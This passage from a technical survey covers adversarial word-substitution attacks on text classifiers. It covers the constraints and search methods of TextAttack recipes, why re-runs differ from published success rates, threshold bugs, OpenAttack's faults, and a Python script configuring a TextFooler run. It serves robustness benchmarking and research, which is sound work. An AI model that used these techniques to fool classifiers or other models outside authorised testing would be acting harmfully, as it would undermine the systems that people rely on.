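which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0.5 when they stand at right angles. The minimum is 0.840845057, an odd-looking number that corrects for an error in the original code. It corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees, or a cosine of 0.88.

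The recipe ends by choosing the untargeted goal function and a greedy search that ranks words by the effect of deleting them. Anyone who assembles TextFooler by hand needs to select deletion explicitly, because the default listed in TextAttack's *search methods* replaces each word with an "unknown" marker. A comment in TextAttack's search code mistakenly attributes this default to TextFooler.

### Short texts and gradual drift

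Two settings of the sentence check have large effects. When the first is on, TextAttack assigns any text of fewer than 15 words a similarity of 1, so every edit passes the check, however much it changes the meaning. The eleven-word review above and "Perfect performance by the actor" are both exempt. The ten-word question "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" would be too, unless the text under attack also included the answer options. For such short texts, TextFooler relies entirely on its word-level rules, so the same recipe is more permissive on a benchmark of short questions than on one of long passages.

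For entailment items, the code counts the words of both fields together. A nine-word hypothesis with a twelve-word premise makes 21 words, so the check applies. But the window around an edit near the start of the hypothesis also includes words from the premise, which the attack cannot change. These identical words probably make the two windows more similar than the two hypotheses alone.

There is little reason to keep the exemption in a new benchmark. With the setting off, the window covers the whole of a short text, and the encoder compares the two versions as usual.

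The second setting determines whether the check compares an edited text with the original or with the version before the latest edit. TextFooler's recipe uses the previous version, in line with Jin and colleagues' pseudocode, so each edit can turn the sentence vector by up to 29 degrees from where the last edit left it. In the worst case, two edits in the same window could turn the vector by 57 degrees in total, and three by 86 degrees, even though each edit passed the check. Successive edits will rarely all turn it in the same direction, however. Comparison with the original would limit the total turn within the window to 29 degrees.

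The word-level check cannot drift in this way, because the repeat rule allows each word to change only once.

Even when comparing with the original, the encoder never measures the combined effect of edits too far apart to share a window, such as two edits 50 words apart in a 200-word review. If a transformation changes several words at once, the code centres the window on only one of them, a limitation that a code comment marks as still to be fixed. A designer who cares about the meaning of the whole passage can set the window to the whole text, but each edit then usually moves the vector less, so the threshold should be stricter.

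### Six recipes, six sets of rules

Morris and colleagues list the settings of every recipe in their appendix, and the table below covers six of the recipes. BAE and BERT-Attack, two attacks from 2020, get their substitutes from a BERT model, which predicts words that would fit in a given position. PSO, also from 2020, searches with a population of altered texts, as the genetic attack does. It takes its substitutes from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks word meanings into basic units, and each substitute shares these units and its part of speech with the original word. All six recipes also apply the repeat and stop-word rules. The angles in brackets put the sentence thresholds on a common scale.

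| Recipe | Substitutes | Other word-level rules | Minimum sentence similarity | Text compared | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 embedding neighbours | Word cosine at least 0.5; same part of speech, noun–verb swaps allowed; premise protected | Angular 0.841 (29°) | 15 words; shorter texts exempt | Previous version |
| BAE | 50 BERT predictions | Same part of speech, noun–verb swaps allowed | Cosine 0.936 (21°) | 15 words; shorter texts exempt | Original |
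| BERT-Attack | 48 BERT predictions | At most 40% of words changed | Cosine 0.2 (78°) | Whole text | Original |
| TextBugger | Misspellings, look-alike characters, 5 embedding neighbours | None | Angular 0.8 (36°) | Whole text | Original |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None | No check | – | – |
| PSO | HowNet words | Premise protected | No check | – | – |

BERT-Attack's similarity threshold of 0.2 allows an angle of up to 78 degrees between sentence embeddings, so the sentence check can reject very little. This is a serious weakness because BERT's predictions only have to fit the context and need not keep the original meaning. For the last word of "the film was good", BERT may well predict "bad", and the recipe has no word-level rule to reject it.

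BAE uses the same kind of predictions and has the strictest threshold in the table, but like TextFooler, it doesn't apply that threshold to texts of fewer than 15 words. In those texts, only the part-of-speech match and the repeat and stop-word rules limit substitutions, so BAE can replace "good" with "bad" because both are adjectives. PWWS and PSO rely on their dictionaries to supply words with the right meaning. TextAttack's PWWS code still imports only the repeat and stop-word rules.

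Having the recipes in one library makes it easy to run them all on the same target and compare the results. Morris and colleagues did this with 1,000 film reviews from MR and a BERT classifier. BAE succeeded on 61.5% of the items it attacked, TextFooler on 88.7% and PSO on 92.7%. Using the same target and dataset for all three is a real improvement on the comparisons of 2017–2019. But PSO has no sentence check, BAE has a strict one on all but the shortest reviews, and each attack takes its substitutes from a different source, so we can't tell from these success rates which has the best search method.

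TextAttack's developers "don't recommend to directly compare Attack Recipes out of the box" because recent attacks set their constraints in different ways. The built-in recipes are suitable for reproducing a published attack. To compare search methods, or to measure a model under rules the benchmark's designer is willing to defend, it is better to choose the constraints first and apply them to every attack.

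### Configuring a benchmark run

The following Python script runs TextFooler with both switches of the sentence check changed. The variable `pairs` is a list of the benchmark's texts with their correct labels.

```python
import textattack
import transformers
from textattack.attack_recipes import TextFoolerJin2019
from textattack.constraints.semantics.sentence_encoders import (
    UniversalSentenceEncoder,
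)

name = "textattack/bert-base-uncased-imdb"
classifier = transformers.AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(name)
reader = transformers.AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
target = textattack.models.wrappers.HuggingFaceModelWrapper(classifier, reader)

attack = TextFoolerJin2019.build(target)
for rule in attack.constraints:
    if isinstance(rule, UniversalSentenceEncoder):
        rule.compare_against_original = True
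        rule.skip_text_shorter_than_window = False
print(attack)

items = textattack.datasets.Dataset(pairs)
settings = textattack.AttackArgs(
    num_examples=500,
    shuffle=True,
    random_seed=1,
    query_budget=1000,
    log_to_csv="items.csv",
    log_summary_to_json="summary.json",
)
textattack.Attacker(attack, items, settings).attack_dataset()
```

The wrapper connects the target model to the attack. It accepts a list of texts and, for a classification task, returns a score for each label. A designer can write a wrapper for any model that provides these scores, including a language model that assigns probabilities to the options of a multiple-choice question. Version 0.3.9 added a goal function for models that return only a label. With such a model, deleting a word provides no information unless the label changes, so an importance ranking is based on much less information.

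The script draws a random sample of 500 items. Items that the target model gets wrong before any perturbation count towards the 500, so a model with 80% clean accuracy would undergo only about 400 attacks.

Fixing the seed makes the random draw of items repeatable. The seed matters even more for recipes with random steps, such as the misspellings in TextBugger and DeepWordBug or the choices in a genetic search. TextFooler itself makes no random choices once the sample is fixed, and sorting candidates alphabetically removes another source of variation.

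The budget should be set explicitly, because TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* lists the default as unlimited. A cap of 1,000 calls per item is generous for single-sentence reviews, on which TextFooler averaged 166 calls in Jin and colleagues' test. Long passages have more words to rank and replace, so the same cap may end many attacks early and make the target look more robust on long items.

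The CSV file records individual results and the JSON file holds the summary. Long runs can save checkpoints and resume from them. `print(attack)` lists every part of the attack with its settings, and Morris and colleagues produced their appendix from this kind of printout. Keeping the printout with the logs lets a later reader see that the run used TextFooler with a modified sentence check, not the shipped recipe.

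The record should also include the library's version. According to TextAttack's release notes, version 0.2.15 changed TextBugger's default settings, so its row in the table above may not match later versions. The same release fixed a bug in the BERT-based word swap, which had picked the least probable words first. That bug could affect any earlier result for BAE or BERT-Attack. Version 0.3.7 changed the recipe for a faster variant of the genetic attack to match its paper.

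Users can also run the same kind of experiment from TextAttack's command line by naming a recipe or listing the parts of a new attack. The 2020 paper separates a part from its settings with a colon, as in `beam-search:beam_width=4`, but the current documentation uses a caret, as in `beam-search^beam_width=4`. One example in the package description by Morris and colleagues is meant to attack a model trained on pairs of Quora questions, but its command loads a model trained on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, so copying it would produce a plausible result for the wrong task.

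### The package in 2026

TextAttack's documentation now lists 24 recipes. Users can run 21 of them by name from the command line, while the French, Spanish and Chinese recipes are available only through Python. Recipes added since 2020 include CLARE, which inserts and merges words as well as replacing them, and "bad characters", which hides its edits in look-alike letters, invisible characters and codes that control the order of text on screen.

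The latest TextAttack release, version 0.3.11, came out in August 2026, more than two years after 0.3.10, which was already available in May 2024. The developers still describe the package as "alpha". Its built-in target models are also old. There were 82 as of October 2020, according to the package description, and most are small classifiers by current standards. They remain useful for reproducing earlier results, but a benchmark for current language models needs its own wrapper.

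Version 0.3.10 added some direct support for language models through prompt augmentation, which edits a prompt with one of the augmenters and collects the model's response to each version. In the demonstration, the prompt is a request for the sentiment of "This movie is great!" The augmenter changes "movie" to "film" or "great" to "fabulous" or "wonderful", and a small model outputs "positive" every time. The feature does not search for edits that make the model fail. It may also edit the instruction in the prompt unless a constraint protects it.

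Installing TextAttack can take more than running `pip install textattack`. Most of the library runs on PyTorch, but its Universal Sentence Encoder loads through TensorFlow Hub, a repository of models for a different framework. TextFooler, BAE, BERT-Attack and TextBugger all need this encoder. A change in TensorFlow broke the connection, and the developers repaired it in version 0.3.5. For installation problems, TextAttack's guide recommends adding the optional TensorFlow packages and using a separate virtual environment. The package description lists Python 3.6 as the minimum, but the guide's example uses 3.8, and the listed minimum is probably out of date. For a published benchmark, the safest course is to save the exact version of every installed package.

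Some recipes also have known problems. TextAttack's code for BERT-Attack includes a warning that the attack is "super slow" and advice to lower the maximum number of candidates from its default. Lowering it saves time but shrinks the search space, so the attack no longer matches the recipe and may succeed less often. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 72 open issues in TextAttack's GitHub repository in April 2025, 16 months before the latest release.

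## Why the same attack gives different numbers in different code, 2020 onward

A recipe meant to reproduce a published attack should have a similar success rate. In October 2020, Morris and colleagues compared their results for five of TextAttack's recipes with those in the original papers. They drew 1,000 random items from each dataset except IMDB, for which they used 100 because some attacks took over four days to run on 1,000 items. The table lists every case with both a published and a re-run rate. SST-2 is a sentiment test built from the same film-review sentences as MR.

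| Attack | Test data | LSTM: published → re-run | BERT: published → re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | IMDB | 97.0% → 73.0% | – |
| BAE | MR | 70.2% → 74.4% | 48.3% → 61.5% |
| BAE | IMDB | 73.2% → 88.8% | 45.9% → 55.6% |
| DeepWordBug | AG's News | 72.5% → 83.4% | – |
| PSO | SST-2 | 93.8% → 96.5% | 91.2% → 91.3% |
| PSO | IMDB | 100.0% → 100.0% | 98.7% → 100.0% |
| PSO | SNLI | – | 78.9% → 91.8% |
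| TextFooler | MR | 96.2% → 97.4% | 86.7% → 88.7% |
| TextFooler | IMDB | 99.7% → 100.0% | 85.0% → 100.0% |
| TextFooler | SNLI | – | 95.5% → 96.3% |
| TextFooler | AG's News | 95.8% → 95.3% | 86.7% → 79.5% |

Nine of the 18 pairs differ by at most three points, and seven differ by more than nine. The re-run rate is higher in 14 pairs, lower in three and equal in one.

Chance explains some of this, mainly on IMDB. TextAttack calculates success rates only over items the model classified correctly before the attack, so each IMDB rate rests on fewer than 100 reviews, probably about 90. With 90 reviews, a rate of 55.6% has a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way, so BAE's rise from 45.9% to that rate against BERT could be chance. The genetic attack's fall of 24 points is too large to be chance, and so is BAE's rise of 13 points on MR, where the re-run covered far more items and the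 margin is only three or four points.

### The causes TextAttack's developers name

For the genetic attack's row, Morris and colleagues used a faster variant that other researchers published in 2019, so the row is not strictly a re-run. The two recipes have the same search settings and cap on words changed, but they use different filters to remove words unlikely to occur in context. The original recipe's filter refers back to the previous altered version of the text and keeps the four candidates that its language model ranks highest for each position. The faster recipe's filter uses a different language model and rejects a word if its probability falls too far below that of the original word. Morris and colleagues consider this filter more rigorous, so they expected a lower success rate. Version 0.3.7 later changed the faster recipe to match its paper, so a current copy of TextAttack may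 not return 73.0% either.

For BAE, they point to differences in the target models. The published LSTMs used counter-fitted embeddings, while TextAttack's used ordinary ones. In counter-fitted embeddings, "film" and "movie" have nearly the same vector, so swapping them barely changes the LSTM's input. An LSTM without this protection should be easier to fool, and both of BAE's LSTM rates did rise. But BAE takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions, so the protection helps only when BERT proposes a synonym. The explanation also doesn't cover the 13-point rise on MR, because the target there was BERT rather than an LSTM.

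The third cause is that TextAttack's version of PSO has more substitute words to try. The original attack had a separate set of HowNet synonyms for each of its three datasets, but TextAttack has to work on any dataset, so its recipe merges the three sets. Morris and colleagues describe the result as "slightly more successful", which fits four of the five PSO pairs but hardly fits the jump from 78.9% to 91.8% on SNLI. The merger may have added more new words for SNLI than for the other two datasets, because SNLI's sentences derive from photo captions and the others are film reviews. Nobody has tested this by running the recipe with the SNLI set alone.

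### Gaps that need another explanation

Morris and colleagues give no reason for DeepWordBug's 11-point rise on AG's News, but the search method is a likely cause. Gao and colleagues' original version misspells the important words without checking how the model responds to each edit. TextAttack's recipe tries several misspellings of a word, keeps the most damaging one and stops when the label changes, so it has more chances to find a failure.

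TextFooler's results against BERT are harder to explain. On IMDB the success rate rose from 85.0% to 100.0%. If the true rate were still 85%, 90 successes in a row would occur about once in two million samples. On AG's News the rate fell by 7.2 points, also more than chance would normally produce with 1,000 items. Because the two changes go in opposite directions, the recipe cannot be uniformly stricter or looser than the original. On the same two datasets, the recipe's LSTM results are within half a point of the published ones. The most likely cause is therefore the BERT models, since Morris and colleagues attacked the ones supplied with TextAttack instead of those Jin and colleagues had trained. However, the LSTM comparison is weak evidence, because both sets of rates are above 95% and a difference would be hard to see.

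The reported share of words changed can differ even when the attack behaves identically. For TextFooler on SNLI, the published figure is 18.5%, while the figure in TextAttack is 7.2%. TextAttack joins the premise and hypothesis into one text, so it probably counts the words of both, while the attack may edit only the hypothesis. Changing 18.5% of a nine-word hypothesis means changing about 1.7 words, which is 7.9% of the total if a twelve-word premise is also counted. Comparing the two percentages directly would wrongly suggest that TextAttack's version needed less than half as many edits.

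Text processing is another probable source of differences. In their paper on the library's design, Morris and colleagues explain that all transformations and constraints share one way of splitting text into words and one standard for part-of-speech tagging. This makes attacks inside TextAttack more comparable with each other, but it also means they process text differently from the original scripts, which had their own tools. If one tagger labels a substitute an adjective and another labels it a noun, a part-of-speech rule accepts the word in one program and rejects it in the other.

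A toolkit may also have to replace settings tuned for the original attack. BERT-Attack required a minimum sentence similarity of 0.4 to 0.7 on datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 on datasets like MNLI, an entailment test. TextAttack applies 0.2 everywhere, on the grounds that nobody can determine the right threshold for real-world use from training data. This is reasonable for a general tool, but it makes the recipe's similarity check on long film reviews much looser than in the original attack.

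The original code can also differ from the paper. On GitHub, a user asked why TextFooler's released code ranks words by replacing each with an "unknown" marker, when the paper deletes them. The user added that the marker would split into four pieces, which might affect how the model processes the neighbouring words. The reply was that both methods had been tried and the difference was "not obvious", but it gave no figures. It also said the marker would not split because it was in the vocabulary. That may be true of the LSTM, but BERT's vocabulary has a different marker for unknown words, so the user was probably right about BERT.

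TextAttack's recipe deletes the word, as the paper describes, but uses the word-similarity threshold from the released code, which is looser than the paper's. The recipe therefore does not exactly replicate either the paper or the code, and a version of TextFooler rebuilt faithfully from the paper alone would be a stricter attack.

### How a missing π changed the sentence check

Sentence-encoder thresholds are especially easy to copy wrongly because some programs measure cosine similarity, cos θ, and others measure angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians between the two sentence vectors.

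According to a comment in TextAttack's TextFooler recipe, the original code forgot the division by π. It calculated 1 − θ and accepted an edit if the result was at least 0.5:

1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which means θ ≤ 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

To keep this limit on the correct scale, TextAttack's developers converted the threshold:

1 − 0.5/π = 0.840845.

The recipe applies this number to angular similarity, so the check allows the same angle as before. Copying the 0.5 unchanged would have altered the attack drastically, because 0.5 allows an angle of 90 degrees as a correct angular similarity and 60 degrees as a cosine.

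Converting BAE's threshold went less well. Garg and Ramakrishnan's paper sets a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8. Their code grew out of TextFooler's, however, and TextAttack's comments on the BAE recipe assume that it inherited the missing π. In that case the code really required 1 − θ ≥ 0.8, or θ ≤ 0.2 radians. The developers converted this in the same way as before:

1 − 0.2/π = 0.936338.

This is a threshold for angular similarity, but the recipe passes it to the sentence check with the metric set to "cosine". In TextAttack's sentence-encoder code, "cosine" means plain cosine similarity, so the check accepts every edit with cos θ ≥ 0.936338, which allows θ up to 0.36 radians. The settings printed in the 2020 paper show the same combination, so Morris and colleagues probably used it in their comparison.

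| Version of BAE's rule | Condition | Largest angle allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the BAE paper | cos θ ≥ 0.8 | 0.64 radians (37°) |
| BAE's code, according to TextAttack's comments | 1 − θ ≥ 0.8 | 0.20 radians (11°) |
| TextAttack's recipe as it runs | cos θ ≥ 0.936 | 0.36 radians (21°) |

Suppose a substitute turns the sentence vector by 15 degrees. Its cosine similarity is 0.966, so TextAttack accepts it. Its angular similarity is 1 − 15/180 = 0.917, so the converted rule would have rejected it if the recipe had named the right metric. BAE's own code would also have rejected it if that code worked as the comments describe, although the substitute meets the condition stated in the BAE paper.

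The looser check is a plausible reason for BAE's higher success rate against BERT, which the developers' explanation about embeddings doesn't account for. It is unknown how much of the 13-point difference comes from this check, because another change tends to lower the success rate. The BAE team told TextAttack's developers by email that its code compared each edited text with the version just before it. The team suggested comparing with the original text instead. TextAttack's recipe does this, which makes it harder for a series of edits to pass the check. If the 2020 runs used a version of TextAttack before 0.2.15, the bug in its BERT-based word swap may also have affected them.

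Anyone who wants the 0.2-radian limit can set the recipe's threshold to cos 0.2, which is 0.980. Changing the metric's name on a finished recipe doesn't work, because the program picks the similarity function when it creates the sentence check. The printout would show "angular" while the check still used the cosine. Running the recipe on the same MR items with 0.936 and then with 0.980 would show how much the mix-up affects the results.

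### OpenAttack, a second toolkit

*OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020) describes a toolkit that does much of what TextAttack does. It includes 15 attacks, six of which TextAttack lacked at the time. Three of the six work on whole sentences, for example by paraphrasing them. Zeng and colleagues thought TextAttack's four-part framework too rigid for such attacks, so they gave each attack in OpenAttack its own program structure. Shared modules handle text processing, access to the target model, substitute words, quality measures, evaluation and data. OpenAttack also supports Chinese and can spread a run over several processes. With two processes, the average time for a PSO attack fell from 102 to 52 seconds per text.

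This freedom makes it easier to add an unusual attack but harder to apply the same rules to every attack. In OpenAttack's version of BAE, for instance, users can supply another sentence encoder through the settings, but the sentence threshold is hard-coded in the attack procedure, so changing it requires editing the source code.

Zeng and colleagues ran all 15 attacks against BERT on 1,000 correctly classified items from SST-2, with default settings and at most 500 model calls per item. Morris and colleagues had also attacked BERT on SST-2, which allows a rough comparison for five attacks.

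| Attack | Success in TextAttack | Success in OpenAttack | Average calls per item in OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.8% | 90% | 130.5 |
| PSO | 91.3% | 82% | 177.9 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.3% | 46% | 22.0 |
| BAE | 66.6% | 77% | 103.0 |
| Genetic attack | 46.5% | 36% | 242.1 |

The cap on calls probably explains much of the difference for PSO. On 100 SST-2 items with BERT, Morris and colleagues found that PSO in TextAttack averaged 3,745 calls per item. The cache handled 3,080 of these, leaving 665 texts for the model to score. Even that is above OpenAttack's limit, so OpenAttack must have cut many PSO searches short if its version searches in a similar way. The genetic attack averaged 1,029 calls, of which 293 reached the model, so the cap matters less there unless OpenAttack counts repeated texts.

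The cap cannot have caused DeepWordBug's 35-point drop, because the attack used only 22 calls on average. SST-2 sentences have roughly 20 words, so ranking the words takes about 20 calls and leaves about two for everything else. OpenAttack's version evidently makes its edits without testing alternatives, much like Gao and colleagues' original, while TextAttack's tries several misspellings per word. The edits may also differ, since OpenAttack's code for the attack contains a table of look-alike characters, such as Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones, whereas Gao and colleagues inserted and substituted random letters.

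Zeng and colleagues say they checked their implementations against the original results, but their paper doesn't include the comparison. The original published success rate for PSO, on the same dataset with a BERT target, was 91.2%, nine points above theirs. In their TextBugger results, the similarity between original and altered texts averaged 0.61, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder. Li and colleagues' original TextBugger stops when similarity falls to 0.8, so OpenAttack's version cannot have enforced that rule on the same scale. Yet it still succeeded on only 25% of the items.

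### Two programs called BAE

BAE is the only one of the five attacks with a higher success rate in OpenAttack, whose developers adapted their version from the code of BERT-Attack. Both toolkits take 50 predictions from BERT for each word, and by default both only replace words, although BAE can also insert them. Most of the other rules differ between the two versions.

- TextAttack ranks a word by deleting it, as the BAE paper prescribes. OpenAttack leaves the word in place, inserts an "unknown" marker after it and measures the effect of the marker.
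- OpenAttack's ranking loop stops one word early, so the attack can never replace the last word of a text. In "the film was good" it could not touch "good".
- OpenAttack stops after changing about 20% of the words. TextAttack's recipe has no such cap.
- OpenAttack's sentence check compares whole texts and has no exemption for short ones.
- OpenAttack rejects a substitute if the part-of-speech tag of any word in the text changes, whereas TextAttack checks only the word it replaced.
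- OpenAttack splits the text at spaces, so a comma stays attached to the word before it. A protected word followed by a comma no longer matches the list of protected words, and the attack may change it.

OpenAttack also has a setting for the minimum score of BERT's predictions, 0.3 by default, but the function that picks the substitutes doesn't use it, so changing it has no effect.

Another fault in OpenAttack can leave rejected words in the text. The code puts each candidate directly into its working copy before checking sentence similarity, and if the check rejects the candidate, it moves on without restoring the old word. Suppose the attack tries "long" in place of "dull" and the check rejects it. If no later candidate lowers the correct label's score, "long" remains in the text while the attack works on the next word, and it doesn't count toward the cap on changed words. The leftover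 word can help fool the model, but it can also lower the similarity of every later candidate and make the attack fail.

Zeng and colleagues' results for BAE look odd. They report that it changed 68% of the words, far above the 20% cap, which leftover substitutes could partly explain. But the same row gives an average edit distance of 5.4. Changing 68% of a 20-word sentence means replacing 13 or 14 words, which takes more than 5.4 edits whether they are counted in letters or words. The average similarity is 0.82, although the code is supposed to return only texts that score at least 0.936. Either the published run used a different version of the code, or some of the measurements are wrong. The 77% success rate is therefore poor evidence that OpenAttack's BAE is the stronger of the two.

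Implementation errors have continued to distort results on newer models. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for attacks that try to make language models produce harmful answers, found that correcting these errors raised success rates by up to 28% with the same model weights, data and attack algorithm.

The two BAE programs are also not independent, because OpenAttack's developers copied TextAttack's threshold of 0.936 and the comment that explains the missing π. OpenAttack links to TextAttack's recipe as the code for *BAE* by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), and so does the paper's record in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing. A researcher who follows either link to check the published 48.3% on MR will find the recipe that gave 61.5%.

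## Comparing search methods with the constraints held fixed, 2020–2024

To find out which search method works best, Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack to vary the search while keeping the substitutes and constraints fixed.

An attack needs a search method because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. If a text has W words and each word has T substitutes, the attack has T + 1 choices at every position, counting the original word. Leaving out the unaltered text, the number of perturbations is

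(T + 1)^W − 1.

If ten words in a text have five substitutes each, an attack can produce 6^10 − 1 = 60,466,175 altered texts. With twenty such words, it can produce about 3.7 quadrillion. Constraints rule out many of these, but usually leave too many for an attack to try them all.

### What each search costs

Greedy search tries every substitute at every position, keeps the one change that most lowers the correct label's score, and repeats the process on the new text. It can miss a pair of edits that works well together if neither edit is the best on its own. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the best b texts at each step, where b is the beam width. Word importance ranking, the method TextFooler uses, visits each word only once.

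The genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation (PSO) both work on a population of p texts for g rounds. In each round, the genetic algorithm picks one word in each text and tries its substitutes. PSO considers the substitutes for every word in each text and draws one of the resulting texts at random. It then mixes that text with the best version found so far from the same starting point and with the best text in the population.

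The table gives rough ceilings for the ten-word example, with p = 60 and g = 20, the settings Yoo and colleagues used.

| Search | Calls grow with | Ceiling for 10 words, 5 substitutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Word importance ranking | W × T | 60 |
| Greedy search | W² × T | 275 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b × W² × T | 1,850 |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | 6,000 |
| PSO | g × p × W × T | 60,000 |

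Doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the number of model queries needed for ranking but quadruples the number for greedy and beam search. The genetic algorithm needs almost the same number whatever the length, so it is inefficient on short texts and relatively more efficient on long ones.

### Five searches in three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues built three search spaces. The first took substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, and required a BERTScore of at least 0.9. BERTScore measures how closely the words of two texts match in BERT's internal vectors. The second took substitutes from HowNet and kept the BERTScore rule. The third took them from WordNet and required a similarity of at least 0.9 on the Universal Sentence Encoder. All three required substitutes to match the original word's part of speech and prohibited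 changing stop words or changing the same word twice.

The original implementations of the genetic algorithm and PSO mixed two texts during crossover without checking whether the result met the constraints. The mixture may contain edits from both texts, so it can differ too much from the original text even when each of the two is similar enough. These methods could therefore have gained successes by violating the constraints. Yoo and colleagues added the missing check so that both methods searched the same spaces as the others. If a child fails the check, their version of the genetic algorithm retries the crossover up to 20 times and then uses one of the parents.

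The attacks targeted BERT and an LSTM on Yelp reviews, MR film reviews and SNLI, but the published LSTM results cover only the two review sets. The next table shows results for BERT, with the average number of calls per successful attack in brackets. "Random order" visits the words in random order but still picks the most damaging substitute for each.

| Search | MR, embeddings | MR, HowNet | MR, WordNet | Yelp, embeddings |
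|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.4% (24) | 29.9% (61) |
| Deletion ranking | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.0% (40) | 33.7% (189) |
| PWWS ranking | 21.0% (41) | 73.6% (205) | 58.2% (71) | 35.3% (259) |
| Greedy | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 59.4% (69) | 39.5% (810) |
| Beam, b = 8 | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 65.8% (303) | 42.7% (5,546) |
| Genetic | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) | 65.6% (1,063) | 37.6% (5,098) |
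| PSO | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 65.4% (2,078) | 47.2% (20,279) |

On MR, deletion ranking's success rate is about 37 percentage points higher in either of the other two search spaces than in the embedding space. Within the embedding space, success rates range only from 17.0% to 21.8% across search methods.

The choice of search method matters much more in the HowNet space, where success on MR ranges from 48.8% to 82.4%. On Yelp, whose reviews are much longer, PSO beats deletion ranking by 13.5 points in the embedding space but makes over 100 times as many calls.

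Deletion ranking does no better than random order on MR in the embedding space. Jin and colleagues found TextFooler's ranking far more effective than random order, but they let the random version change only as many words as TextFooler had changed. In this comparison, random order could continue through the whole text, so a bad order mostly adds edits. In the HowNet space on Yelp, where there are more substitutes, deletion ranking succeeds on 91.9% of reviews and random order on 72.3%.

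PSO and beam search have the highest success rates overall. Across the 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, PSO's success rate averages only 1.2 percentage points higher than that of beam search with b = 8, and PSO typically needs about six times as many calls. The genetic algorithm has a higher success rate than this beam search in only one combination and uses more calls in 11.

Yoo and colleagues also question the value of PWWS, because plain greedy search usually succeeds more often and often needs fewer calls on short texts. This is a little harsh, since PWWS needs less than a third of greedy search's calls on Yelp in the embedding space and beats deletion ranking by 20 points on MR in the HowNet space.

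The averages in brackets leave out failed attacks, so they understate the resources a whole run uses. They also cover different items for each search method, because each average includes only the items that method broke. A method that breaks harder items therefore has their higher resource use counted in its average.

Comparing methods at the same query budget is fairer. On Yelp and MR, the ranking methods do better when the budget is small, but greedy and beam search overtake them as it grows. On SNLI, ranking the words wastes calls. In the embedding space, greedy search succeeds on 19.8% of items with an average of seven calls, while deletion ranking succeeds on 18.5% with an average of 22, most of them used to delete words in order to rank them.

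Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and ranking for anything longer unless computing time is no concern. Beam search also changes fewer words, which is an advantage for a benchmark. On Yelp reviews that every search method attacked successfully in the embedding space, it changed 3.2% of the words, compared with 6.9% for deletion ranking and 6.6% for PSO. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) adopts beam search for the same reason.

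For anyone rebuilding the ranking search, the code is a better guide than the pseudocode in the appendix. The pseudocode ends the whole attack at the first word with no allowed substitute, which would happen almost immediately on many texts in the embedding space. The reported success rates make it very unlikely that the experiments ran this way.

### TextFooler's search against the genetic search

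Morris and colleagues used the same approach to test whether TextFooler had a better search than the genetic attack, as Jin and colleagues' comparison had implied. They ran both searches against BERT on 1,000 MR reviews, first under TextFooler's own constraints and then under stricter ones chosen using human ratings. The stricter constraints required a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and added a grammar checker.

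| Constraints | Search | Success | Words changed | Calls per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's ranking | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,225.7 |
| Strict | TextFooler's ranking | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27.1 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,431.6 |

The genetic search succeeds on more reviews under both sets of constraints, which reverses the implied ranking. Its lead under the strict constraints is at most 14 reviews, so the result under TextFooler's looser constraints is better evidence. To get the extra successes, the genetic search makes 42 times as many calls under the looser constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones.

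Tightening the constraints lowers the success rate of both searches by more than 80 percentage points. Most of the drop comes from the word-similarity threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed it from the strict set, TextFooler's search succeeded on 52.9% of MR reviews. The search succeeded on 28.7% when they removed the sentence check instead, and on 11.6% when they removed the grammar checker.

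### Are the tests too easy and the constraints too strict?

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) argued in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that such tests can reveal very little about search methods. They had tried to improve on existing searches with DiscreteZOO, which samples a word's neighbours, estimates which direction in the embedding space reduces the model's performance most, and moves to the nearest word in that direction. It barely improved on existing methods, so they tested some very simple ones.

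Their simple methods go through the words in random order, try one substitute for each, and keep it if the model's score for the correct label falls. The substitute is the closest allowed neighbour, the farthest one or a random one. In Yoo and colleagues' embedding space, these methods succeeded against BERT on 11% to 12% of MR reviews with about five calls each, compared with 21.8% for beam search.

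Search methods are hard to tell apart under strict constraints because they have few substitutions to choose from. At a similarity of 0.9 or more, a word in the counter-fitted embeddings has an average of only 0.72 neighbours. Most words have none, and those with any have 2.63 on average. With no constraints, the methods were also hard to tell apart, because nearly every search succeeded on almost every item. Berger and colleagues concluded that the models were too easy to break and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods.

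Their appendix contains a third setting, which lowers the word-similarity and BERTScore thresholds from 0.9 to 0.7. The table compares all three settings for BERT on MR.

| Method | Thresholds of 0.9 | Thresholds of 0.7 | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest neighbour | 11.1% | 27.0% | 55.5% |
| Random neighbour | 11.5% | 33.6% | 68.3% |
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3% | 36.1% | 78.3% |
| Random, repeated changes allowed | 17.3% | 63.9% | 98.7% |
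| Deletion ranking | 17.0% | 78.8% | 99.8% |
| Beam, b = 8 | 21.8% | 90.2% | 100.0% |

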